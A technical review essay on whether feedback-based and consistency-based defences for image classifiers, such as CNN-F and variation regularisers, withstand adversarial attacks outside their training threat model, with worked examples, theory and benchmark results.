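# Do feedback-based defences generalise to adversarial attacks unseen in training?

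## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to its input that makes it answer wrongly, or answer a request it should refuse. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Attackers of language models can disguise a harmful request as role-play. The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to answer the altered inputs correctly.

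A feedback-based defence uses the model's own outputs, reconstructions or internal states as a signal to correct its processing or its training. Suppose a classifier labels an altered photograph of a shoe as a bag. If the model can also generate the features of a typical bag, those features will probably match the photograph poorly, and the model can use the mismatch as a signal to revise the label. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the attacker altered the photograph, so proponents of such defences often expect them to work against attacks not included in training.

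*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) states the claim clearly. It reports that a convolutional neural network, a standard design for classifying images, "generalizes better to unseen attacks" when feedback connections are added. When reviewers for the NeurIPS conference asked that year how the method compared with existing robust models, the team replied that feedback improves on adversarial training and also generalises better to unseen attacks. Whether that is true depends largely on what "unseen" means, because researchers use the word for quite different things.

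### Adversarial examples, budgets and norms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it, even though the model classified the original correctly. Researchers quantify "slightly" in a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. For images, the usual threat model allows any altered image whose distance from the original is at most a budget, written ε (epsilon).

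There are several ways to measure that distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) used budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Since image files commonly store 256 levels of brightness, a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps.

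*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why eight steps can matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts each of the n values by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the budget per pixel is tiny.

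An invented classifier labels CIFAR-10 images, which have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds the results, and answers "ship" if the total is above zero and "truck" otherwise. A picture of a ship scores +2. An attacker then lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, in every case by 8/255, or about 0.031 (ignoring pixels already at full black or white). The total falls by 0.031 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8, to −2.8, so the classifier answers "truck". Random noise of the same size, with each sign chosen by coin toss, would typically move the total by only about 0.09. Real models can fail as badly. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

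The two norms also permit different changes. The attack on the ship has an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, an attacker who changes only one value, by 0.5, stays within the L2 budget but makes a change 16 times the L-infinity budget. A model that withstands every change within one budget may still fail on changes within the other.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

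Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form in which most later work discusses it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of allowed changes δ to the input, for instance all those with an L-infinity norm of at most 8/255. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep the resulting loss low on average over the data.

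If the true inner maximum is small, no change in S will fool the model, however the attacker searches. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers use the highest value that a particular attack finds, and the protection depends on how well that attack searches. The objective also contains no term for changes outside S.

### The attacks that recur

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller such steps and brings the image back into the allowed set after each one; "PGD-40" means forty steps. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients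 alone would do significantly better than PGD.

That conjecture slightly overstated the strength of PGD as it was then used. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of its failures to its fixed step size and the usual loss function. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks without hand-tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using its gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack) was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower.

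Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reports that a defence called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its original evaluation but less than 10% under the paper's stronger attack. One common cause of such overestimates is gradient masking, where a defence looks robust because its gradients are of no use in finding the adversarial examples that exist.

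Their remedy was SPSA, an attack that does not use the model's gradients. The attacker randomly raises or lowers each pixel value in the image by a small step and queries the model, then repeats this on the original image with every step reversed. The difference between the two outputs gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and averaging over many random patterns improves it.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. This is useful when the attacker has no access to the target, but surviving such an attack is weak evidence for a defence, because the attack's success depends on how similar the two models are. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack but had a true robust accuracy of 0%.

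### Three senses of "unseen"

An unseen attack is one that was absent from training, and it can be absent in at least three ways.

The weakest sense of "unseen" is a new search method within the same allowed changes. For example, a developer trains with FGSM at some ε and tests with PGD at the same ε. Huang and colleagues ran this test, among others. Success is useful, but the adversarial training objective already covers this case in principle, because its inner maximum ranges over every allowed change, however the attacker finds it. If a network trained with FGSM fails against PGD, the most likely cause is the one-step search in training, which a developer can fix by training with PGD.

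Testing with a larger perturbation budget than was used in training, such as 16/255 after training at 8/255, is more demanding because the training objective does not cover the larger perturbations. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) reports that attackers can often find adversarial examples just outside the trained region. Its hypothesis is that ordinary adversarial training forces the network to be highly confident everywhere inside that region, and that this confidence does not extend sensibly to points outside it. The other "unseen" test in the 2020 feedback paper was of this kind, using PGD in training and stronger PGD in testing.

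The claim is most interesting for a new attack family, where the attacker changes the input in a different kind of way from the attacks used in training. For example, a defence trained on small pixel changes might face an attack that bends or recolours the image. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test suite for such cases on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and devised four new attacks for it. They concluded that the defences existing at the time gave little robustness to these attacks. Neither of the two 2020 tests described above involved a new family, so even complete success in them would not settle this version of the claim.

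It is hard to say whether an attack counts as unseen when only the norm has changed since training. An attacker who switches from L-infinity to L2 still makes small pixel changes, so the attack arguably belongs to the same family, but L2 allows the one-pixel change described earlier, which L-infinity forbids. Stutz and colleagues count other norms as unseen. It is safest to name both norms and let the reader judge.

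*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) notes that earlier papers used "unforeseen" inconsistently and proposes a formal definition. The source is the set of changes used in training, and the target is the set available to the attacker. An adversary is unforeseen only if the target strictly contains the source, meaning that the attacker can make every change covered in training and others as well. If the target lies within the source, the adversary is foreseen. Under this definition, a PGD attack on a model trained against FGSM at the same budget is foreseen.

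The definition is usefully strict, but it fits new families of attack imperfectly. The set of all bent images neither contains nor lies within the set of small pixel changes, so it counts as unforeseen only if the attacker may use both bending and small pixel changes. Dai and colleagues also point out a problem with the looser usage. One well-known method trains on a broad "perceptual" attack, which limits changes by a measure of how similar two images look to people, and is then reported to be robust to recolouring, spatial distortion and other attacks. Those attacks have new names, but much of what they can do was already within the set of changes used in training.

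### What the attacker knows

All three senses concern what the developer had available during training. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for robustness to several attacks at once, accordingly treats unforeseen attacks as a case where the learner has partial knowledge. What the attacker knows about the defence is a separate matter. An attack is adaptive if its designer used knowledge of the defence to target the whole defended system. An off-the-shelf recolouring attack can be unseen, but it is not adaptive because it was designed without regard to the feedback loop. PGD rewritten to follow the loop through all its rounds, at the budget used in training, is adaptive but not unseen.

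The adaptive test matters a great deal for feedback-based defences because the feedback loop can interfere with a standard attack. Gradients may vanish or explode over many rounds of correction, and some steps may have no usable gradient. Croce and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who knows about the correction and has the parameters of every model involved. They also note that AutoAttack, the usual benchmark for a static model (the underlying model without its test-time correction), was not designed for defences that optimise while they run. They call those defences "adaptive" too, but the term "test-time defence" avoids confusion with the adaptive test.

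### The forms of feedback, and a fair comparison

Defences differ in where they use feedback. In generative feedback inside the network, as in the 2020 design, the model generates features from its own predicted label and repeats its forward pass until the label and features agree. A test-time defence changes the input, activations or parameters while the model processes that input, often to reduce some measure of internal disagreement. Consistency training uses feedback only in the training target, so that the model learns to respond to an altered input as it does to the unaltered one.

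To show that any of these adds something to adversarial training, a comparison must hold everything else fixed, starting with the architecture. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, so a defence that adds an auxiliary network may gain simply from being larger. The training data must also match, since extra data can raise robustness by itself. So must the training attack, including its budget, its number of steps and the proportion of unaltered images in each batch. Stutz and colleagues note that leaving half the images unaltered improves accuracy on such images but typically lowers robustness, which is enough to bias a comparison if only one side does it.

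Compute is the hardest of these to equalise. The nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues examined took between 2 and 518 times as long per input as the static models they were built on. A developer with enough compute for several passes per image could instead use it to run a larger, adversarially trained static network, and a comparison that omits this option favours the feedback defence.

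## Theory: why self-consistency might protect against new attacks, and what it does not guarantee

Huang and colleagues took inspiration for their generative feedback from the Bayesian brain hypothesis, which holds that the brain corrects what it perceives using an internal model of how its sensory input arises. They built a convolutional neural network with feedback (CNN-F) on this pattern and proved a theorem about the network.

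### A classifier that also generates features

The internal model in CNN-F jointly describes the features h, the label y and the latent variables z. The features are the values that the first few layers compute from an image, and the latent variables are a large set of on/off switches that nobody observes directly. The switches are necessary because a label contains far less information than the features. For example, the label "shoe" doesn't specify which way the shoe points or where its edges lie.

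Huang and colleagues took this model, the deconvolutional generative model, from earlier work. It starts with a label and converts it into a coarse map of feature values. At each layer, the switches turn some values off, and the classifier's weights, applied in reverse, convert the rest into a finer map. The last map, g, is the prediction of the features, and the model treats the actual features as g plus Gaussian noise.

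A maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable value of one quantity given the others. Huang and colleagues call three estimates self-consistent if each is the MAP estimate given the other two:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y p(y\mid \hat h,\hat z),\qquad \hat h=\arg\max_h p(h\mid \hat y,\hat z),\qquad \hat z=\arg\max_z p(z\mid \hat h,\hat y)$$

Because the noise is Gaussian, the second estimate is the generated map g. Separately, ĥ should match the features h that the network computed from the actual image.

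### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem states that p(y | h, z), the probability of each label given the features and switches, has the same mathematical form as the output of a convolutional network with two modified operations, AdaReLU and AdaPool. The theorem assumes that the length (L2 norm) of the generated map, the prior probability, and the normalising constant in p(z | y) are the same for every label.

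The proof begins with Bayes' rule, which splits log p(y | h, z) into log p(h | y, z) + log p(z | y) + log p(y), minus a term that does not depend on the label. The first term, log p(h | y, z), depends on the squared distance between h and g. If g always has the same length, only the inner product of h and g can favour one label over another. The labels have equal prior probability, so log p(y) drops out, and the third assumption reduces log p(z | y) to a sum over the switches. Huang and colleagues then show, layer by layer, that the inner product plus this sum is proportional to the class score from an ordinary forward pass.

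Normalising the features satisfies the first assumption, and a balanced dataset satisfies the second. The paper gives no comparable way to enforce the third, and the version of the theorem that includes normalisation still assumes it.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. AdaReLU does the same where the generated feedback value is zero or positive, but where it is negative, AdaReLU first reverses the sign of the feedforward value. With feedforward values (2, −1) and feedback values (1, −3), ReLU gives (2, 0) and AdaReLU gives (2, 1). AdaReLU keeps the second feature because its feedforward and feedback values are both negative. If the first feedback value were −1 instead of 1, AdaReLU would give (0, 1), discarding the strongest feature because its feedforward and feedback values have opposite signs.

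AdaPool works similarly on small regions of the feature map. From a region containing 3 and −4, ordinary max pooling keeps 3. AdaPool also keeps 3 if the feedback value is zero or positive, but keeps −4 if the feedback value is negative.

The definition of AdaReLU does not quite match the proof. The proof multiplies each feature by its switch, which would pass the second feature on as −1, whereas the printed formula passes it on as 1. The two results differ in sign whenever a feature and its feedback are both negative, so strictly the theorem covers a slightly different operation.

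### The iterative algorithm

CNN-F first encodes the image into features with k convolutional layers. The remaining layers, with ordinary ReLU and max pooling, produce a first set of class scores and switches. The feedback pathway generates a feature map from these, using the raw class scores (logits) instead of the single winning label so that uncertainty between classes is not lost. The algorithm then moves the current features part of the way towards the generated ones:

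$$\hat h_{t+1} = \hat h_t + \eta\,\big(g_{t+1} - \hat h_t\big)$$

Here η is the step size. With η = 0.1, a current feature of 1.0 and a generated feature of 0.6, the new value is 1.0 + 0.1 × (0.6 − 1.0) = 0.96. The updated features go forward through the network again, now with AdaReLU and AdaPool, and the intermediate layers are updated the same way. This gives new class scores, and the cycle repeats. Setting η to 1 would replace the current features with the generated ones, but Huang and colleagues found that the gradual update made training easier and the network more robust.

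The algorithm stops after a fixed number of iterations, whether or not the three estimates agree. If the generated value in the example stayed at 0.6, a second iteration would bring the feature to 0.924, so the two iterations would close 19% of the gap. Huang and colleagues used two iterations and this step size for their main CIFAR-10 results. They also estimate the switches greedily, one layer at a time with the others held fixed. The network therefore moves towards self-consistency but may not reach it.

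Training combines a classification loss with reconstruction losses, all calculated at every iteration. The reconstruction losses penalise differences between the generated features and those computed from the image, so the network learns to generate as well as classify.

### The clean-data argument

The case for generalisation rests on the idea that natural images, or their features, occupy a small part of the space of possible values. A model that learns to generate features from unaltered images learns roughly where that part lies. An attack that fools the classifier probably pushes the features out of it, and the feedback then pulls them back. If so, the correction should work as well against an attack that bends the image as against one that makes small changes to its pixels.

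Huang and colleagues found some support for this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. CNN-F was more robust than the same network without feedback, even though neither had trained on adversarial images. *Predify* (2021) makes a similar case for a different feedback network, based on predictive coding, a theory of the brain in which higher areas predict the activity of lower ones. The network's feedback connections learn without labels, and *Predify* used neither adversarial training nor settings tuned to each attack.

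*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) makes the broadest version of the claim. It classifies images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and calls its method, RDC, "agnostic to specific threat models". In the paper's own tests, RDC kept 89.45% accuracy under StAdv, an attack that bends images slightly, and beat networks adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks by 12.3 percentage points under L2 attacks. If those figures withstand adaptive attacks, generative models can protect across attack families, though RDC has no feedback loop like CNN-F's.

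The argument applies less clearly to networks that also undergo adversarial training. Huang and colleagues trained one version of CNN-F so that the features it generated from a PGD-altered image matched those of the unaltered image, so the network learned its correction partly from attacks. All their CIFAR-10 results come from this version, so training on clean data alone cannot explain them.

### What the theorem leaves open

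The theorem concerns only the form of the classifier, not its accuracy under attacks of any kind or size, so it would hold even for a network that failed on every adversarial image. Huang and colleagues compare it with a known result about Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple generative model whose label probabilities have the same form as logistic regression. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed with handwritten 3s and 7s that linear classifiers can be extremely vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Deriving a classifier from a generative model therefore does not by itself make it robust.

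In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) assume that a generative model captures the distribution of images and derive upper limits on how robust a broad class of classifiers can be to L2 changes. The best models of the time fell far short of those limits. Better defences may therefore be possible, but the limits don't show that any particular network comes near them.

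Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, studied classifiers that choose the label under which an image is most probable. They proved that even a nearly optimal classifier of this kind is not guaranteed to detect adversarial inputs. They trained robust models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but robustness "completely breaks down on CIFAR10". The proof does not apply directly to CNN-F, which corrects inputs instead of rejecting them, but it undermines the premise that an adversarial image must look improbable to a good generative model.

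Another problem is that a wrong label can satisfy self-consistency perfectly. In an invented model with two labels, two features and only one setting for the switches, a shoe generates the pattern (0, 1) and a bag generates (1, 0). The two patterns have the same length and the labels are equally likely, so all three constancy assumptions hold. The most probable label for any features is the one with the nearer pattern, and the most probable features for a label are its pattern.

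A photograph of a shoe has features (0.4, 0.6), which are nearer to the shoe pattern, (0, 1), than to the bag pattern, (1, 0). An attacker shifts each feature by 0.15, to (0.55, 0.45), and the first pass gives "bag". The feedback then generates the bag pattern. With a step size of 0.1, the features move towards it, to (0.595, 0.405) after one iteration and about (0.64, 0.36) after two. The process approaches (1, 0) with the label "bag", which is exactly self-consistent. The features (0, 1) with the label "shoe" are also self-consistent, and the image only determines which of the two answers the process approaches.

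Separately requiring the generated features to match the image does not prevent the error in this example. The attacked features lie 0.64 from the bag pattern and 0.78 from the shoe pattern, so "bag" is again the better match. The unaltered photograph's features lay 0.57 from the correct pattern, so the attack has barely increased the mismatch. If the attacker can shift each feature by 0.3, to (0.7, 0.3), the distance to the bag pattern falls to 0.42, and the wrong answer fits better than the right one did before the attack.

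An attacker who knows about the defence can look for such points by searching for a change that raises the classification loss while keeping the mismatch low, or by running PGD on the output of the whole loop. The clean-data argument assumes that successful attacks leave the region of natural features, but an adaptive attacker can search for attacks that stay inside it. The anti-adversary defence, which alters each input to raise the model's confidence in its own first answer, likewise depends on that answer being right.

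The example is simpler than any real network, and it lets the attacker move features directly. CNN-F has many layers and switches, and the paper's plots for a Fashion-MNIST image show feedback moving altered versions back across the decision boundary towards the original. Correction is possible, then, though the definition doesn't guarantee it. Letting the attacker move features is also partly realistic, because feedback in the main CIFAR-10 design reaches back only to the features after five blocks of ordinary layers. A change to the pixels passes through those layers before any correction begins.

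### A bound on the gap between two threat models

A useful guarantee would limit how much worse a model performs when the attacker can do more than the developer trained for. Dai and colleagues derived such a limit in 2022, using the source (the changes in training) and the larger target set available to the attacker. They divide a model f into a feature extractor φ and a final classifier that acts on the features. L_S is the average loss under the worst change in the source S, and L_T is the same for the target T. Their bound is:

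$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert \varphi(x_1)-\varphi(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

The constants ρ and σ limit how fast the loss and the final classifier can change with their inputs. Dai and colleagues call the expectation on the right the variation. It is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over the data.

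The proof takes the worst target change and the worst source change to the same image. Their losses can differ by at most ρσ times the distance between their features. The target contains the source, so both changes belong to the target and this distance cannot exceed the maximum in the formula.

The developer cannot calculate the target's variation without knowing the target. Dai and colleagues therefore ask when low variation on the source implies low variation on the target. They define an expansion function, which converts the source variation into an upper limit on the target variation. The function must increase with the source variation and fall to zero as that variation does, and the limit must hold for every feature extractor the developer might end up with.

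The ship-and-truck classifier from the earlier example illustrates this. Its only feature is its total score, which varies by about 2.8 across the L2 budget of 0.5 and by about 9.6 across the L-infinity budget of 8/255. The ratio is about 3.5, the highest possible for a linear score on images of this size, whatever the weights. If a developer trains on L2 changes and halves the score's variation across the L2 budget, the upper limit on its variation across the L-infinity budget also halves.

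Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists between such norms for linear feature extractors, provided the extractor does not stretch some directions far more than others. For neural networks, they have only measurements from 315 saved versions of adversarially trained networks. They could draw a straight line above every measured pair of source and target variation, including pairs where the target was StAdv.

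### The regulariser and its results

The bound suggests adding the source's variation to adversarial training as a penalty:

$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell\big(f(x'),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert\varphi(x')-\varphi(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the second term, PGD starts from two random alterations of the same image and changes both to push their features further apart. Training then pulls those features together. This term depends only on the difference between the model's features for the two altered images, not on the correct label, so the regulariser is a form of feedback during training. In the main experiments φ is the whole network, and the penalty acts on its class scores.

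Dai and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with one kind of attack, then tested it against larger budgets, against StAdv and against a recolouring attack. In every test the attacker could also use the training attack. The last column below gives worst-case accuracy, the share of images on which the model withstands every attack in the set.

| Training attack | λ | Unaltered images | Training attack only | L-infinity, 12/255 | L2, 1.0 | StAdv | Recolouring | All attacks |
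|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 66.5% | 0.3% |
| L2, 0.5 | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 67.3% | 11.8% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 48.8% | 12.6% |

The StAdv results are the most relevant because StAdv belongs to an attack family not used in training. The L2-trained network's accuracy against it rose from 0.8% to 34.4%, which is good evidence that a consistency signal can help beyond the training family. Recolouring is a much weaker test because it defeated almost no images that the training attack had not already defeated. The improvement was also uneven, as the L-infinity-trained network gained nothing against L2 attacks and lost about ten percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

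Worst-case accuracy remained low in absolute terms. A ResNet-18 trained on all four test attacks reached 27.2% against them, compared with 11.3% and 10.6% for the two regularised networks when the attacker could not also use the training attack. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised worst-case accuracy only from 0.4% to 3.1% with L2 training. The CIFAR-10 results were consistent across three training runs, and the four parts of AutoAttack gave broadly similar accuracies, with no sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack suits this defence because the penalty is applied only during training, so the model is static at test time. Training can take up to three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

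Adding the penalty to the perceptual training described earlier gave more mixed results. Worst-case accuracy over L-infinity, L2, StAdv and recolouring attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9% at the smaller of two perceptual budgets, but only from 27.8% to 28.8% at the larger. Training on a broader attack therefore gave most of the benefit even without the penalty.

These results support the regulariser more than they support the bound as a predictor of loss. Dai and colleagues used slopes fitted to their measurements to predict the loss on several targets. For the unregularised L-infinity network, the predicted loss at 16/255 was 12.85 and the actual loss was 2.44. With regularisation the figures were 3.64 and 1.76, which is closer but still loose. The actual loss exceeded the prediction in two of twelve comparisons, once by 0.35, so the fitted version is only an estimate, not a proven upper bound.

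The later paper *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) removes the condition that the target contain the source. It considers any two attacks and measures how far each can move the class scores from those of the unaltered image. The gap between the model's losses under the two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of these distances, averaged over a sample, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The bound therefore also applies when training covers small pixel changes and the new attack bends the image. However, it depends on the distance for the new attack, which a developer who has never seen that attack cannot measure.

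The paper's regulariser penalises the distance between the scores for altered and unaltered images. It raised worst-case accuracy over L2, StAdv and recolouring attacks by 5.48 percentage points in a setting where the developer fine-tunes the model as each attack becomes known. That figure therefore measures adaptation to new attacks more than protection against unseen ones.

### What the bound would require of feedback

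For the 2022 bound to apply to CNN-F, φ would have to cover the whole loop, from the image to the class scores after the last iteration. The feedback would then need to give every permitted version of an image nearly the same scores. Huang and colleagues report accuracies and reconstructions, but not how far apart these scores are.

The shoe-and-bag model shows why feedback does not guarantee low variation. If the attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.15 in either direction, two altered versions of an image can lie up to 0.42 apart. For a clear shoe at (0.2, 0.8), every version approaches the shoe pattern, and enough feedback iterations reduce this distance almost to zero. For the less typical shoe at (0.4, 0.6), some versions approach the shoe pattern and others the bag pattern, so the distance grows to about 1.41. The average distance across images therefore depends on how many lie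 close to a boundary.

AdaReLU adds another difficulty because its output can jump. If a feedforward value is 2 and the feedback value drops from slightly above zero to slightly below it, the output falls from 2 to 0. No constant σ can bound such jumps, so AdaReLU cannot be part of the final classifier. It can be part of φ, but the variation must then include the jumps.

The clean-data argument faces the most serious obstacle. If training uses only unaltered images, the source for each image contains only that image, so variation on the source is zero for every network, robust or not. Dai and colleagues prove that in this case no expansion function exists without some restriction on the networks. A feedback architecture could supply that restriction if it guaranteed low variation under new attacks for every network that training might produce, but the CNN-F theorem doesn't establish this.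 Adversarial training avoids the problem because its source contains altered images, though the bound would then apply equally to a static network with the same variation.

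## How generalisation across attack families is measured

The theory doesn't predict how well a feedback-based defence will withstand a new attack family, so researchers have to measure it. A sound test has five steps:

1. Choose the training attacks, and record the budget and search method of each.
2. Hold out whole attack families, so that they influence neither the training nor the choice of settings.
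3. Set budgets that make the held-out attacks comparable.
4. Run each attack until more searching finds almost no further errors.
5. Report accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under each attack, and worst-case accuracy over all the attacks.

### Choosing what to hold out

A held-out attack should come from a family not used in training, but some papers call an attack "unseen" when little more than the search method has changed.

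In *Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples*, Wen, Rios and Itti (2020) modified the biases in a network's last layers. A bias is a number that a layer adds to its result whatever the input. They trained the network on unaltered images but updated these biases using only the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does with pixels. They call this training with FGSM and count PGD as an unseen attack. However, their FGSM test and their main PGD test both allowed L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, so only the search method differed.

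They also ran PGD with an L2 budget of 0.3, their only test with a new norm. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the defended network's accuracy under this attack was 16.23%, only slightly more than the undefended network's 15.11%. On MNIST the undefended network's accuracy was still 97.26%, so the attack was too weak to show whether the defence helped.

*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) adds ten learned tokens to the sequence of image patches that a vision transformer processes. It trains these tokens to keep the features of an altered image close to those that the original network computes from the unaltered image, which is a form of consistency training.

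The training attack was 30-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and it pushed the features away from their original values. The classification test used PGD with the same budget and number of steps, but to raise the classification loss. Under this attack, the tokens raised the accuracy of a large version of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, from 0.3% to 62.9%. However, only the attack's objective was new, and it made the same kind of change to the images as in training. Switching to AutoAttack at the same budget would also change only the search for that perturbation.

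Pulfer and colleagues also assume that the tokens stay secret, so they created the test images using the network without the tokens. This is in practice a transfer attack, though they call it "white-box" because the attacker knows everything else about the model.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count closely related attacks as separate families. *MultiRobustBench* covers nine types of attack on CIFAR-10. Three limit the pixel changes by their L2, L-infinity or L1 norm (L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes). Two bend the image (StAdv and an elastic attack based on it), two alter its JPEG-compressed form, one recolours it, and one limits the change by perceptual distance.

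A plain average over these nine types gives the three norm attacks a third of the weight. A defence that scored 70% on those three and 20% on the other six would average about 37%, but only 30% if each of the five groups had equal weight. Held-out tests are also less informative when the held-out attack is related to one used in training. If a developer trains on StAdv, a good result on the similar elastic attack is weak evidence that the defence generalises to new families.

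### How ImageNet-UA builds and calibrates its attacks

ImageNet-UA, the test suite that Kang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has changed between versions of their paper. An early version had four new attacks and used a measure called UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness) to score models. The fourth version has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and uses a different measure, UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy).

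In the fourth version, each attack is a function A(x, δ) that produces an altered image from the original image x and a set of adjustable values δ. The attacker can produce any image in the set

$$S_x^{A,\varepsilon}=\{A(x,\delta)\;:\;\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

where the norm is L2 or L-infinity, depending on the attack. The attacker then uses PGD to search for the δ that does most damage. The budget ε limits δ, not the pixels, so the change to the image can be large and easy to see.

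For example, in the Elastic attack, δ holds a small displacement for every pixel. The attack smooths these displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, which gently warps the image. The JPEG attack uses δ to change the compressed form of the image, which describes each small block as a mixture of wave patterns, and then converts the result back into pixels. The Wood attack overlays concentric rings and uses δ to adjust them.

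Those three belong to a core set of eight that determines the score. The others are Glitch, which shifts the colours within horizontal bars, Gabor, which covers the image with textured noise, Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons, Pixel, which makes blocks of the image coarser, and Snow, which adds snowflakes. Developers may not use the core attacks to build a defence, but they may tune it on the other eleven, which include fog, blur and whirlpool effects. UA2 is the mean accuracy over the core set:

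$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here f is the model and ε_A is the budget for attack A. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high budget, and the main results use the medium one.

These budgets limit different things and have no common unit. The medium budget, for example, is 3/255 for JPEG, 0.25 for Elastic and 15 for Snow. Kang and colleagues therefore checked whether people could still recognise the altered images. Raters chose the right label for 95.4% of the unaltered images and, on average, for 91.2% of the altered ones, so most of the attacks leave the content intact.

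Glitch was the exception, as raters labelled only 80.2% of Glitch images correctly and judged 16% of them corrupted or ambiguous, compared with 92.0% and 2.0% for Elastic. A model's errors on Glitch therefore partly reflect a harsher budget. Even when people label images from two attacks equally well, the attacks can differ greatly in how much they harm a classifier, so a human study can't make budgets fully comparable.

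### Running attacks to convergence

A weak attack can reverse the ranking of two models. When Kang and colleagues applied their attacks without optimising δ, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy, while one trained on L2 attacks kept 43.2%. With optimisation, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 1.6% and the L2-trained network's to 13.9%.

The core attacks used 80 to 100 PGD steps and the most effective step sizes found in a search. When two models were evaluated repeatedly with five random seeds, their scores varied by about 0.1 percentage points or less. The results therefore don't depend on a lucky starting point, but this check can't detect adversarial examples that PGD misses from every starting point.

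The large version of DINOv2 has the highest UA2 of any model tested, 27.7%, but that score may be too high because the core attacks use ordinary PGD. Without adversarial training, the model kept 15.3% accuracy under ordinary L-infinity PGD at 4/255, but its accuracy fell to zero under the two improved versions of PGD from AutoAttack. The same change lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

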